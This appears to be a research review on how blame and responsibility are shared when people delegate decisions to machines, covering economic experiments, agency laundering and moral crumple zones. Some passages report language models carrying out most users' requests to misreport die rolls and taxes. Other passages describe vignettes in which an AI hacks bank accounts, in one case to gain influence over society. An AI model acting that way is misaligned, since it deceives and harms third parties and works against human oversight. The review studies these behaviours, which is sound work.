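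Perhaps everyone acted well. The program may make fewer dangerous mistakes than nurses do on their own, without leaving any group of patients worse off, and the developer may have done all it could to make the program safe. The hospital may have tested it properly and had good reasons for the countersignature, and the nurse may have been right to go on to the next patient. In that case no one is to blame for the man's death. The nurse might still choose to answer for it, and his family could still ask for an explanation and compensation, since neither depends on anyone deserving blame.

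## Do people use machines to avoid guilt and punishment?

The nurse in the previous section would have been better off with more control, but some people would rather have less. A manager who has to choose whom to dismiss may be relieved if a consultant draws up the list, and even more relieved if a program does.

Economists have studied whether people avoid guilt and punishment by delegating to human agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha et al., 2022) describes two such experiments. In one, people who could appoint an agent to share out money tended to pick agents who gave little away. In the other, by Bartling and Fischbacher, people could punish unfair decisions, and delegating shifted the punishment to the agent. A machine may not work as well, since no one can punish it. Even if it does, feeling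 less guilty or escaping punishment would not make the person who delegates any less blameworthy.

### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, ran a version of it in Jena with 399 participants, mostly students. The dictator chose between an equal split, which gave everyone 5 units, and an unequal one, which gave her 6 and the recipient 1. A unit was worth €2, so the selfish choice earned her an extra €2 and cost the recipient €8.

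Some dictators decided alone. Others decided alongside a second person, and the unequal split went through only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer made the second choice. It chose selfishly as often as a human dictator had in an earlier session, and participants knew this. Another participant still received the second dictator's pay, so the choice affected the same number of people in both kinds of team.

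Before they learned the outcome, the dictators rated how responsible they felt for it, and how guilty they would feel about an unequal split, on scales from 0 to 100. Dictators paired with a computer felt 2.4 points less responsible than those paired with a person, and expected to feel 0.9 points guiltier. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the estimates are rough because each group had only about 61 active dictators. The true difference in guilt could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points lower to 12 points higher with a computer. Dictators did feel almost 19 points more responsible for their partner's pay when a computer made the partner's choice, which makes sense because this partner had no say.

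People who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible for the outcome than those who shared the decision with a person and, by subtraction, about 16 points more responsible than those who shared it with a computer. Sharing the decision with a computer therefore seems to have reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much as sharing it with a person. Guilt hardly changed. Selfish choices were rarest among people who decided alone and most common among those paired with another person, but these differences were not significant either.

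The dictators who shared a decision had little reason to feel less responsible. The unequal split required both of them to choose it, so either could still protect the recipient by choosing the equal one.

### Does delegating reduce punishment?

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating protects people from others' disapproval. At a German university, 149 participants had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine a third participant's pay. The agent was either another participant or an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room. The researchers drew one of the ten answers at random, and the third participant received extra money if it was right.

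Participants could then add up to 40 units (€4) to the pay of the person who had made this decision for them, or take up to 40 away. They set an amount for each possible case before knowing which one had occurred. When the outcome was good, delegating made no significant difference to the amount. The table gives the average amounts for bad outcomes.

| Available agent | Decider's own answer was wrong | Agent's answer was wrong | Difference |
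|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 (p = 0.56) |
| Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 (p = 0.041) |

Every figure in the table is a reward, so escaping punishment here means only that people who delegated to the algorithm received, on average, about 44 cents more than people who had failed by themselves. The result is also fragile. To show that machines protect people better than human agents do, we need to know whether 4.43 is reliably larger than 0.97, and we can't conclude that just because the result is significant in one group and insignificant in the other. Feier and colleagues call their findings a first indication and say that others need to replicate them.

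Participants did not seem to use the algorithm to avoid guilt or punishment. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, which is not a significant difference. They were more likely to delegate if they thought they had made many mistakes, so they were probably trying to get the third participant a better result. Participants gained nothing from a wrong answer, so the experiment concerns blame for failure rather than for selfishness.

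Other evidence on punishment is mixed. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people more for delegating to a person than to a computer, whatever the outcome. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let evaluators punish real people who had behaved selfishly, some of them after receiving advice. Evaluators were more lenient if the advice had encouraged selfishness than if there had been no advice, and harsher if the person had ignored advice to be generous. They held people more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human, but did not punish them differently.

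In some experiments the machine only advises and the person decides, whereas the algorithm that Feier and colleagues used solved the puzzles itself. People may excuse a failure more readily when the machine did the work, but no one has shown this by varying only the machine's role.

### Choosing a machine as a go-between

If machines offer moral relief, some people should be willing to give something up to use one. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. Using ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% of participants chose it anyway, and they gave away significantly less money. In a control condition, a simple computer program followed the same procedure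 in place of ChatGPT, so the researchers could separate the effect of ChatGPT's apparent responsibility from the effect of social distance.

Participants with more generous dispositions were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman explain that someone who feels bad about keeping the money gains more from using a go-between than someone who doesn't. Participants who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. This fits the idea that they were offloading responsibility, though some may have decided ChatGPT was more responsible because it suited them to think so.

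In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied a decision in which participants had no money of their own at stake. They could fund a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both donations reduce the risk that young children will die. The researchers paid out one donation in ten. Participants could also hand over the choice, in which case they would never learn which donation went ahead.

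In a study of 800 people, mostly students, 17% of those who could delegate the choice to an AI did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate it to another participant. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. Making the donation real rather than hypothetical raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. However, people who chose to delegate may have felt less responsible to begin with.

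People may instead have delegated to the AI because they thought it would choose better. In the student study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI gave this as a reason, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, about 4% expected a better choice and 44% mentioned handing over responsibility, but this group had only 27 people.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that people believed in the AI partly because the belief was convenient. Participants who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at an average of 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave AI an average rating of 2.47 in both cases. The difference is small, but the researchers assigned participants at random, so it is unlikely to reflect opinions they already held. Someone who comes to trust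 a machine because she wants to avoid a decision has a poor excuse if that trust proves misplaced.

### Rolling dice through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) varied how people instructed the machine. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on. They could lie about any roll.

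The average roll of a fair die is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5, so ten honest reports earn 35 cents on average. The ten rolls that participants saw also added up to 35. Someone who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents, which is 25 cents (about 71%) more than an honest participant earned.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported die rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple program to report them. In the rule group, participants stated which number the program should report for each face of the die. To cheat, they had to specify a false report, such as a 6 whenever the die showed a 1. In the training-data group, they chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one contained some inflated reports and one contained only sixes. In the goal group, they turned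 a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| Who reported, and how | What a full cheater did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported ten sixes | 95% |
| A program with explicit rules | Told it to report a 6 for every face | About 75% |
| A program with chosen training data | Chose the examples with only sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a broad goal | Set the dial to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

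In a second experiment with 801 people, those who could use the program could also choose to report for themselves. About half of them used the program, whichever way of instructing it they were offered. Those who used it were about as honest as the corresponding groups in the first experiment.

The researchers had not expected honesty to fall in the rule group, because these participants had to spell out every lie. It may have fallen partly because people who report their own rolls must decide ten times whether to lie, while people who write rules decide only once. That cannot explain the much larger fall in the goal group, since the rule and goal groups both acted only once. But participants in the goal group, who turned a dial, could get the money without stating a false number.

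The 15% figure needs some care because the researchers counted only people who chose "maximize accuracy" as honest. The program aimed for a total between 35 and 60 cents, depending on the dial. If the seven settings were evenly spaced, each step was worth about four cents. Someone one step away from full accuracy therefore counted as a partial cheat, though she may have thought of her choice as a compromise rather than a lie. The main findings still held when the researchers relabeled the dial and when they measured how far people inflated their reports instead of sorting people into categories.

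### Who carries out a request to cheat?

People can give vague instructions to other people as well as to chatbots, which lets researchers compare the two. In a third study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 participants reported die rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the study found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

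The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, and later repeated the test with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer wanted, but many still refused requests for full cheating and reported the rolls honestly. Without additional warnings, Llama carried out 79% of these requests and the other three models carried out 98%. The gap between people and machines remained when each received instructions meant for the other.

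A fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, declared their income, and paid a 35% tax to the Red Cross on the amount they declared. On average, people wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. Machines carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax game.

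So a dishonest person may get more help cheating from a machine than from a person, even if her request is no worse. A human agent can refuse, and may make her ashamed of having asked. Warnings made the machines less likely to comply with dishonest requests, but the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's own message, which a user who wants the machine to cheat has no reason to add.

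These compliance rates describe models released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat when given the chance. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports a team task in which the share of agents that cheated alongside a silent teammate ranged from none for Claude Opus 5.5 to all for GPT-5.6 Sol. The task did not measure whether models obey a user who asks them to cheat, but the results suggest that we should not expect one compliance rate to hold for all machines.

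### Giving up control on purpose

Someone who sets the dial to "maximize profit" voluntarily gives up precise control, such as whether the program will turn her third roll into a 4 or a 6. She gives up very little that matters, because she still decides how far the program should favour profit over accuracy, and it follows the setting.

The person setting the dial also knows that she is trading accuracy for profit, because the dial is labelled that way. In the training-data version, a separate group of participants looked at the three sets of examples, and most correctly predicted how the program would behave after learning from each. A person who chooses the dishonest set can therefore foresee the result. The false reports are easy to trace back to her choice, and she is no less blameworthy than if she had typed in ten sixes herself.

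The vagueness may still protect her from guilt. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest, and that a broad goal makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. This plausibly explains what people did, but the study does not show that they felt less guilty. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions afterwards and found no clear pattern.

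Avoiding punishment can't have been much of a motive in these experiments, because the participants faced no penalty for cheating. In everyday life, a vague instruction can also protect the person who gives it from blame by others. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, contrasts telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with asking them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it. If investigators found written rules for lying, the person who wrote them would struggle to deny their intent, whereas someone who gave just a broad goal could claim to have wanted only legal deductions.

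People who say they didn't know what a machine would do are sometimes telling the truth. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental-pricing algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing. One landlord who used such a program to raise her income might have had no idea how it worked, while another who gave it the same instruction might have guessed and preferred not to ask. Whether either is to blame depends on what she knew or should have known.

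### Agency laundering

People affected by a decision may ask for an explanation. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) argue that using a machine to avoid giving one can be a wrong in itself, which they call "agency laundering".

They begin with an example that involves no machine. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it, but she fears her colleagues' anger. So she leaves the decision to a committee of people she picked because she knows they also want to abolish the subject. When colleagues complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals make illegal income look legitimate by mixing it with legal income.

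On their definition, someone launders her agency if all of the following are true:

1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. She ensures that another person, group or process has some causal responsibility in that area.
3. She claims or implies that what it does has some morally relevant quality, such as being neutral or reliable.
4. She thereby obscures how far she is causally responsible herself.
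5. As a result, she fails to account properly for events for which she is morally responsible.

The department head is wrong to mislead her colleagues about the committee, but Rubel and colleagues think the deeper problem is that she has made herself harder to hold responsible. In their view, being morally responsible for something means being open to demands to justify it. The department head's colleagues can ask why she set up a committee, but they don't know to ask why she wanted the subject gone.

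Delegation does not always have this effect. Suppose another department head also wants to abolish the subject and expects any committee to agree with her, but she sets one up because she believes departments should make such decisions together. She may also obscure her own part in what happens, but she only has to account for her decision to set up the committee, and she can explain that decision honestly.

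In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica discovered that advertisers on Facebook could target a group of users labelled "Jew hater", and that Facebook's system suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users had entered in their profiles. Rubel and colleagues regard this as a clear case of agency laundering. The explanation described where the categories came from, but Facebook had built the system and was selling advertising through it.

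A hospital manager could do the same with the program that ranks emergency patients. Suppose she sets it to minimise average waiting time, knowing that patients with complicated problems will wait longer. When one of them complains, she says that an objective system ranks the patients. That may be true, but the patient needs to know why she chose a goal that put him at a disadvantage.

By this standard, most participants in the experiments were not laundering their agency. No one asked the people who set the dial to explain themselves, so at most they were hiding something from themselves. The participants who delegated their puzzles, apparently because they expected to do badly, were more like the second department head.

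Agency laundering also differs from a responsibility gap, because a launderer is responsible but makes this hard to see. When a company says no one could have predicted what its algorithm would do, it may be describing a real gap or hiding a choice, and we may have to see its instructions and test results to find out which.

Oddly, the definition does not mention intention. A manager who sincerely believes that her program is neutral could meet all five conditions. She would still owe her patients a better explanation, but calling what she does "laundering" wrongly suggests that she is dishonest.

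### When delegation makes people more cooperative

Delegating to a machine can encourage generous behaviour in some conditions and dishonesty in others, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a research review. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues is an example of delegation encouraging generosity. Groups of six played a game in which each person started with 40 units and paid 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose the rest of their money.

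If all six pay 2 units in every round, the fund reaches its target of 120 exactly and each person keeps 20. Anyone who pays less keeps more, if the others make up the difference. Of the 12 groups that played for themselves, 8 reached the target. In another 15 groups, each participant chose a program to play for them, and 13 of these groups succeeded. When participants could adjust the program's behaviour, 7 of 8 groups succeeded.

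The researchers suggest that a program works as a commitment device. Someone who plays the game herself may be tempted to stop paying halfway through, or may stop out of anger at a player who has paid nothing. Once she has chosen a program, she can't change course. Giving up control protects her plan from her later impulses, even if it doesn't make anyone feel less responsible.

This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest because there were so few groups. Fisher's exact test comparing 8 successes out of 12 with 13 out of 15 gives a p-value of about 0.36, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The machine also may not have been essential. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe work by de Melo and others in which people behaved more fairly both when they programmed a machine to act for them and when they only had to say in advance what they would do in every possible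 situation.

Planning ahead is not enough to make people behave well, since people who wrote explicit rules for the die-roll program also planned ahead, and they cheated more than people who reported for themselves. But the two games have different incentives. In the group game, contributing also protects a person's own money, so a program that keeps contributing can serve both her interests and the group's, whereas honesty in the die-roll task only costs her money.

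### Would people do the same for more than 25 cents?

None of these experiments involved a serious injury or a risk of losing one's job, so it is hard to know how far the results apply when more is at stake. Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and the loss fell on the researchers rather than on someone the participants could picture. A larger gain would be more tempting, but if someone could get badly hurt, guilt might hold people back more strongly. Guilt might also give them a stronger reason to use a machine, as the donation study hints.

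The results have some value despite the small stakes. Köbis and colleagues point out that behaviour in die-roll tasks predicts some dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport, and that their tax game resembles a decision many people face. But the evidence for the die-roll prediction comes from people who acted themselves rather than through a machine. It does not show that someone who cheats through a dial for a few cents would use a machine to deny a patient treatment.

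After trying the task themselves and instructing both kinds of agent to do it, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues therefore recommend always giving people the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default.

Outside the laboratory, using a machine to avoid punishment could also backfire because, as the researchers note, delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. According to Scientific American, one participant in the tax game wrote to the AI, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." A tax inspector could find such a request in the chat history, whereas an accountant might forget receiving it.

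## Whom do onlookers blame when a person and a machine shared control?

After a real accident, the person nearest the machine can get more blame than she deserves, even though people who delegate to machines may hope to be blamed less if something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the driver, though a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

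### Three Mile Island and Flight 447

On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the flow of secondary cooling water while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and the water that should have cooled the core drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they judged it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

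Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. She objects that "human error" usually means an operator's error, although in this case designers had left out the indicators and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe.

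Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but by then the plane was at such an extreme angle that the computer treated its reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. At one point, one pilot was pushing forward while another pulled back, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

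French investigators described failures of feedback and training as well as the crew's mistakes, while American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and was replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Flight 447 is a harder case for Elish than Three Mile Island, where the operators lacked the information they needed. Elish acknowledges that the pilots had enough information to recover. They also had more than four minutes between the sensors freezing and the crash. She argues that the design of the cockpit and years of relying on the autopilot had made it hard for them to use that information. That is a reason to blame them less, but it does not show that they deserved no blame.

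### Why the nearest person attracts blame

Part of the explanation is how regulators define a malfunction. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the failure counts as the pilot's, because the software met its standard. American aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computer does.

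Another reason is that onlookers can easily see when an operator fails to step in, while a design decision made years earlier is much harder to see. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests that the operator's visible failure makes her a tempting target for blame, although she is often not the most culpable person involved.

Operators do not always become crumple zones. After the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients, the New York Times used the words "Computer Mistake" in a headline. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones to form mostly right after highly publicised accidents, before anyone knows much about the causes.

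A crash in Arizona in March 2018 fits this expectation. A self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Within days, television stations repeatedly showed footage of the safety driver glancing down at her lap, and the local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's original automatic brakes, which would probably have stopped it in time. The safety driver was inattentive, but the public saw this long before it learned about the brakes.

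Other writers have since applied the term to medicine. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who approves a triage category but has no way to check it.

People may even blame an operator for doing what she should have done. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a control room where the alarm system is so much more accurate than the operator that she does best, over time, by always following it. She still carries out the action, but she adds nothing to what the alarm system has already determined, so the paper's measure puts her causal responsibility at zero. If the alarm is wrong, people may still hold her responsible for trusting it.

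Elish's cases show that crumple zones can form, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so we cannot infer from them how common the pattern is. Newspaper coverage also differs from what readers conclude. To find out whether people judge operators unfairly, researchers need to keep the accident the same and vary who was in control.

### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied this question with fictional crashes in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver stepped in and steered into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in.

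When only one driver made a mistake, participants rated that driver much higher for blame and causal responsibility, by 64 points on a 100-point scale in the first study. Whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both made a mistake, the human's ratings were about 17 points higher than the machine's in each of the first two studies. Awad and colleagues traced this difference to a fall in the machine's ratings when it had a human partner. The table shows the machine's average ratings, which combine blame and causal responsibility.

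| Main driver | Second driver | First study (786 people) | Second study (382 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | None | – | 75.6 |
| Machine | Another machine | 68.0 | – |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human | Machine | 53.4 | 48.5 |

Some of the fall may be reasonable. Participants may have thought of the two machines in the all-machine car as one system that had made two mistakes, whereas the machine with a human partner had made only one. This would not explain why participants judged the human more harshly than the machine when both failed in the same car.

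However, the human in these stories was not a moral crumple zone. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier preprint on the same question, includes one of the vignettes. Hank rounds a bend on a mountain road, sees a man walking ahead and finds that his brakes have failed. The other lane is empty, but he decides not to move into it. The car's software could override him but doesn't, and the man dies. Hank clearly meets the control and knowledge conditions because he could have prevented the death and knew what would happen, so participants were right to blame him. The study's question is whether they blamed the machine too little.

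The difference also varied widely between studies. It was about 4 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles. In the last and largest study, with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was only 2.6 points. The difference went the same way in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, so the tendency seems real. But a difference of 2.6 points gives much weaker support than one of 17 for the researchers' worry that juries will put too little pressure on manufacturers.

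### Does blame move from the machine to the person?

These ratings do not establish that blame shifted from the machine to the human driver. Participants rated each driver on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could assign a great deal of blame to both. In the second study, the researchers' statistical model estimated a blame rating of about 75 for a human main driver and about 51 for the machine monitoring him, a total of roughly 126.

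When participants rate the person's and the machine's blame on separate scales, blame has shifted only if one rating falls as the other rises. The machine's rating might fall by 15 points when it gets a human partner without the human's rating rising at all. Asking participants to divide exactly 100 points between the two would hide this difference, because every point they took from the machine would have to go to the human, even if they only wanted to blame the machine less.

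*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) offers better evidence of a shift, using a story based on Sparrow's autonomous bomber. Half the participants read that a general had sent out an experienced human pilot, who then bombed the surrendering soldiers. The other half read the same story with an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in place of the pilot. The final sample had 103 people from the United States, 87 from Japan and 117 from Germany.

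In all three countries, participants held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one. They held the general more responsible when he sent the AI. The average rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the general's rating seems to have risen by about as much as the pilot's fell.

In Kneer and Christen's study, the general received more blame when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human, but less than the human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. This seems to contradict their discussion, where they write that people partly excuse a commander who works with an autonomous system. A commander who replaces a human pilot with a machine may attract more blame than before, but still less than the pilot who used to do the killing.

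Participants also blamed the AI. Its average rating was above the midpoint of a seven-point scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly above or below it in Japan. Many people are evidently willing to hold a robot morally responsible, at least when a researcher asks them to rate one, although Sparrow had written that we typically baulk at the idea. The study asked about causal responsibility separately, so participants are less likely to have meant only that the AI had caused the deaths. Kneer and Christen suggest that participants may have imagined the AI had malicious intentions, or treated it as if it had a mind without really believing it did. In either case, people may well direct at machines some of the desire to punish that underlies Danaher's retribution gap.

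*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that blame shifted between humans and machines when neither supervised the other. Across three studies with 628 participants, a human and a machine acted independently in stories about driving, medicine and the military. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, more blame for the human meant less for the machine, and vice versa. People may treat machines more like humans when each acts independently, and more leniently when a human is supposed to be supervising. But Meier and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements directly, and their stories differ from Awad's in other ways.

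### Drivers who could not take over in time

Hank had time to choose, but drivers of partly automated cars often have very little, because the car may drive perfectly for an hour and then require them to take over at once. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, review the evidence on how this affects drivers. Someone who only supervises gradually loses track of the traffic and of what the car is doing. To take over safely, she has to notice the alert, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. She may be able to grab the wheel in a moment, but understanding the situation again takes longer, and the car may crash before she does.

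People are also bad at staying alert when nothing happens. Some drivers pick up their phones, but even a driver who is trying to concentrate may find that her mind has wandered. Even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise autopilots for long periods. Elish adds that skills fade when automation takes over. The two junior pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots mainly monitor the systems, so they had rarely used the skill they needed in the emergency.

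Beckers and colleagues recruited 250 licensed drivers and gave each one of five versions of a story. In every version, a car that has driven itself successfully for a long time reaches a situation it can't handle and tells its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. She fails, and it crashes. The versions differed in what she was doing beforehand:

| Distraction | Robyn's choice | Her mind wandered |
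|---|---|---|
| None | She was watching the road | – |
| Short | She looked for a podcast | She thought about dinner |
| Long | She read news articles | She daydreamed about a holiday |

Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and less able to take over, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible they held her. Those who thought she had little chance of avoiding the crash held her about as responsible as those who thought she had a good chance. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were 65 points lower for the car than for Robyn, and 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants did not hold the car or the manufacturer more responsible when she was less able to act.

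Participants held Robyn more responsible if she was distracted than if she was watching the road. Whether she was reading the news or daydreaming made no significant difference, although only reading the news was a decision. The length of the distraction made no significant difference either. However, the printed description of the long daydream has Robyn inattentive for only "a few seconds", so if participants saw that wording, the study was a weak test of duration.

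Participants' written explanations suggest that many blamed Robyn for her earlier choices. They wrote that she had chosen to buy or drive such a car, that the manual required her to supervise it, and that she should have expected it to fail. This argument is sensible when a driver decides to read the news. It is weaker when a driver's mind wanders, since people can't stay alert for hours just because they are instructed to. It hardly applies to the driver who was watching the road and still failed. Yet the researchers found no sign that blame shifted to the car or its manufacturer even in her case.

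Only a few participants mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react, and those who did held the driver less responsible. Of the 250 participants, 201 never or rarely drove partly automated cars, so some of their harshness toward the driver may come from not knowing how hard the task is. Beckers and colleagues did not test whether explaining the difficulty would change anyone's mind.

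### Passengers who were never in control

Having no control might protect drivers from blame even if having limited control does not. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its manufacturer if the occupant could not override it. But *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) found that people still place some blame on the occupants of driverless cars.

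Seven experiments with 2,668 participants compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. The vehicle always injured a pedestrian in the same way, and the owner or passenger had no direct control over it. Participants held both the owner and the passenger in the driverless taxi more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi. This was true in China and South Korea, whether or not participants imagined themselves as the owner or passenger, and even if that person was not in the car.

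Participants held people in driverless cars more responsible because they thought such people should have foreseen what might happen. They did not think these people had more control over the driving. In this report's terms, participants applied the knowledge condition to people who did not meet the control condition at the time of the accident.

Blaming the owner has some justification. He chose the car, and if he had good reason to think it was unsafe, blame can be traced to that choice. Blaming the robotaxi passenger is harder to justify. She can foresee that a driverless taxi might hit someone, but everyone who takes an ordinary taxi knows the same about human drivers. To be blamed, she would have to be taking a riskier ride than an ordinary one or know something about it that other passengers don't. Participants may also have judged the passenger in an ordinary taxi leniently because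 there was a driver to blame instead.

The finding shows that people may still place some blame on a passenger when the car has no steering wheel. It concerns a difference between passengers, so it does not mean that people mainly blame robotaxi passengers.

### Who chose the goal, and who chose the means?

Chatbots and other AI agents allow finer degrees of control than a steering wheel does, because a user can dictate every step or just name a goal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how the degree of control affects blame, using stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and steals money.

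With low AI agency, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. With medium agency, the user asks it only to make money, and it decides to hack. With high agency, it also chooses the goal of making money, reasoning after interacting with the user that money would increase its influence over society. About 50 participants judged each version, rating the user and the AI separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

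| AI agency | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.7 | 47.4 | 134.1 |
| Medium | 49.7 | 73.7 | 123.4 |
| High | 49.4 | 73.2 | 122.6 |

Between low and medium agency, the user's rating fell by 37 points while the AI's rose by 26, so blame shifted towards the machine. A dishonest user might hope for this when she gives a vague instruction, like the participants in the previous section who turned a dial towards profit. But Carro and Lagnado's user had an innocent goal, and people may be less forgiving of someone who suspected that the machine would break the law.

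Blame barely changed between medium and high agency. The user still received 49 points even though the AI had set the criminal goal by itself. That seems like a lot of blame for someone who hadn't even asked for money, but 49 is an average, and participants probably disagreed. In an earlier study with the medium-agency story, the user's average was 45 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was 35. If answers were spread evenly over the whole scale, the standard deviation would be only about 29. Many participants must therefore have blamed the user very little and many others a great deal, with few regarding her as half to blame.

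Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. The next table compares the blame that a human and an AI received in the same role.

| Role in the theft | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the accounts as instructed | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Decided to hack the accounts, and did so | 94 | 74 |

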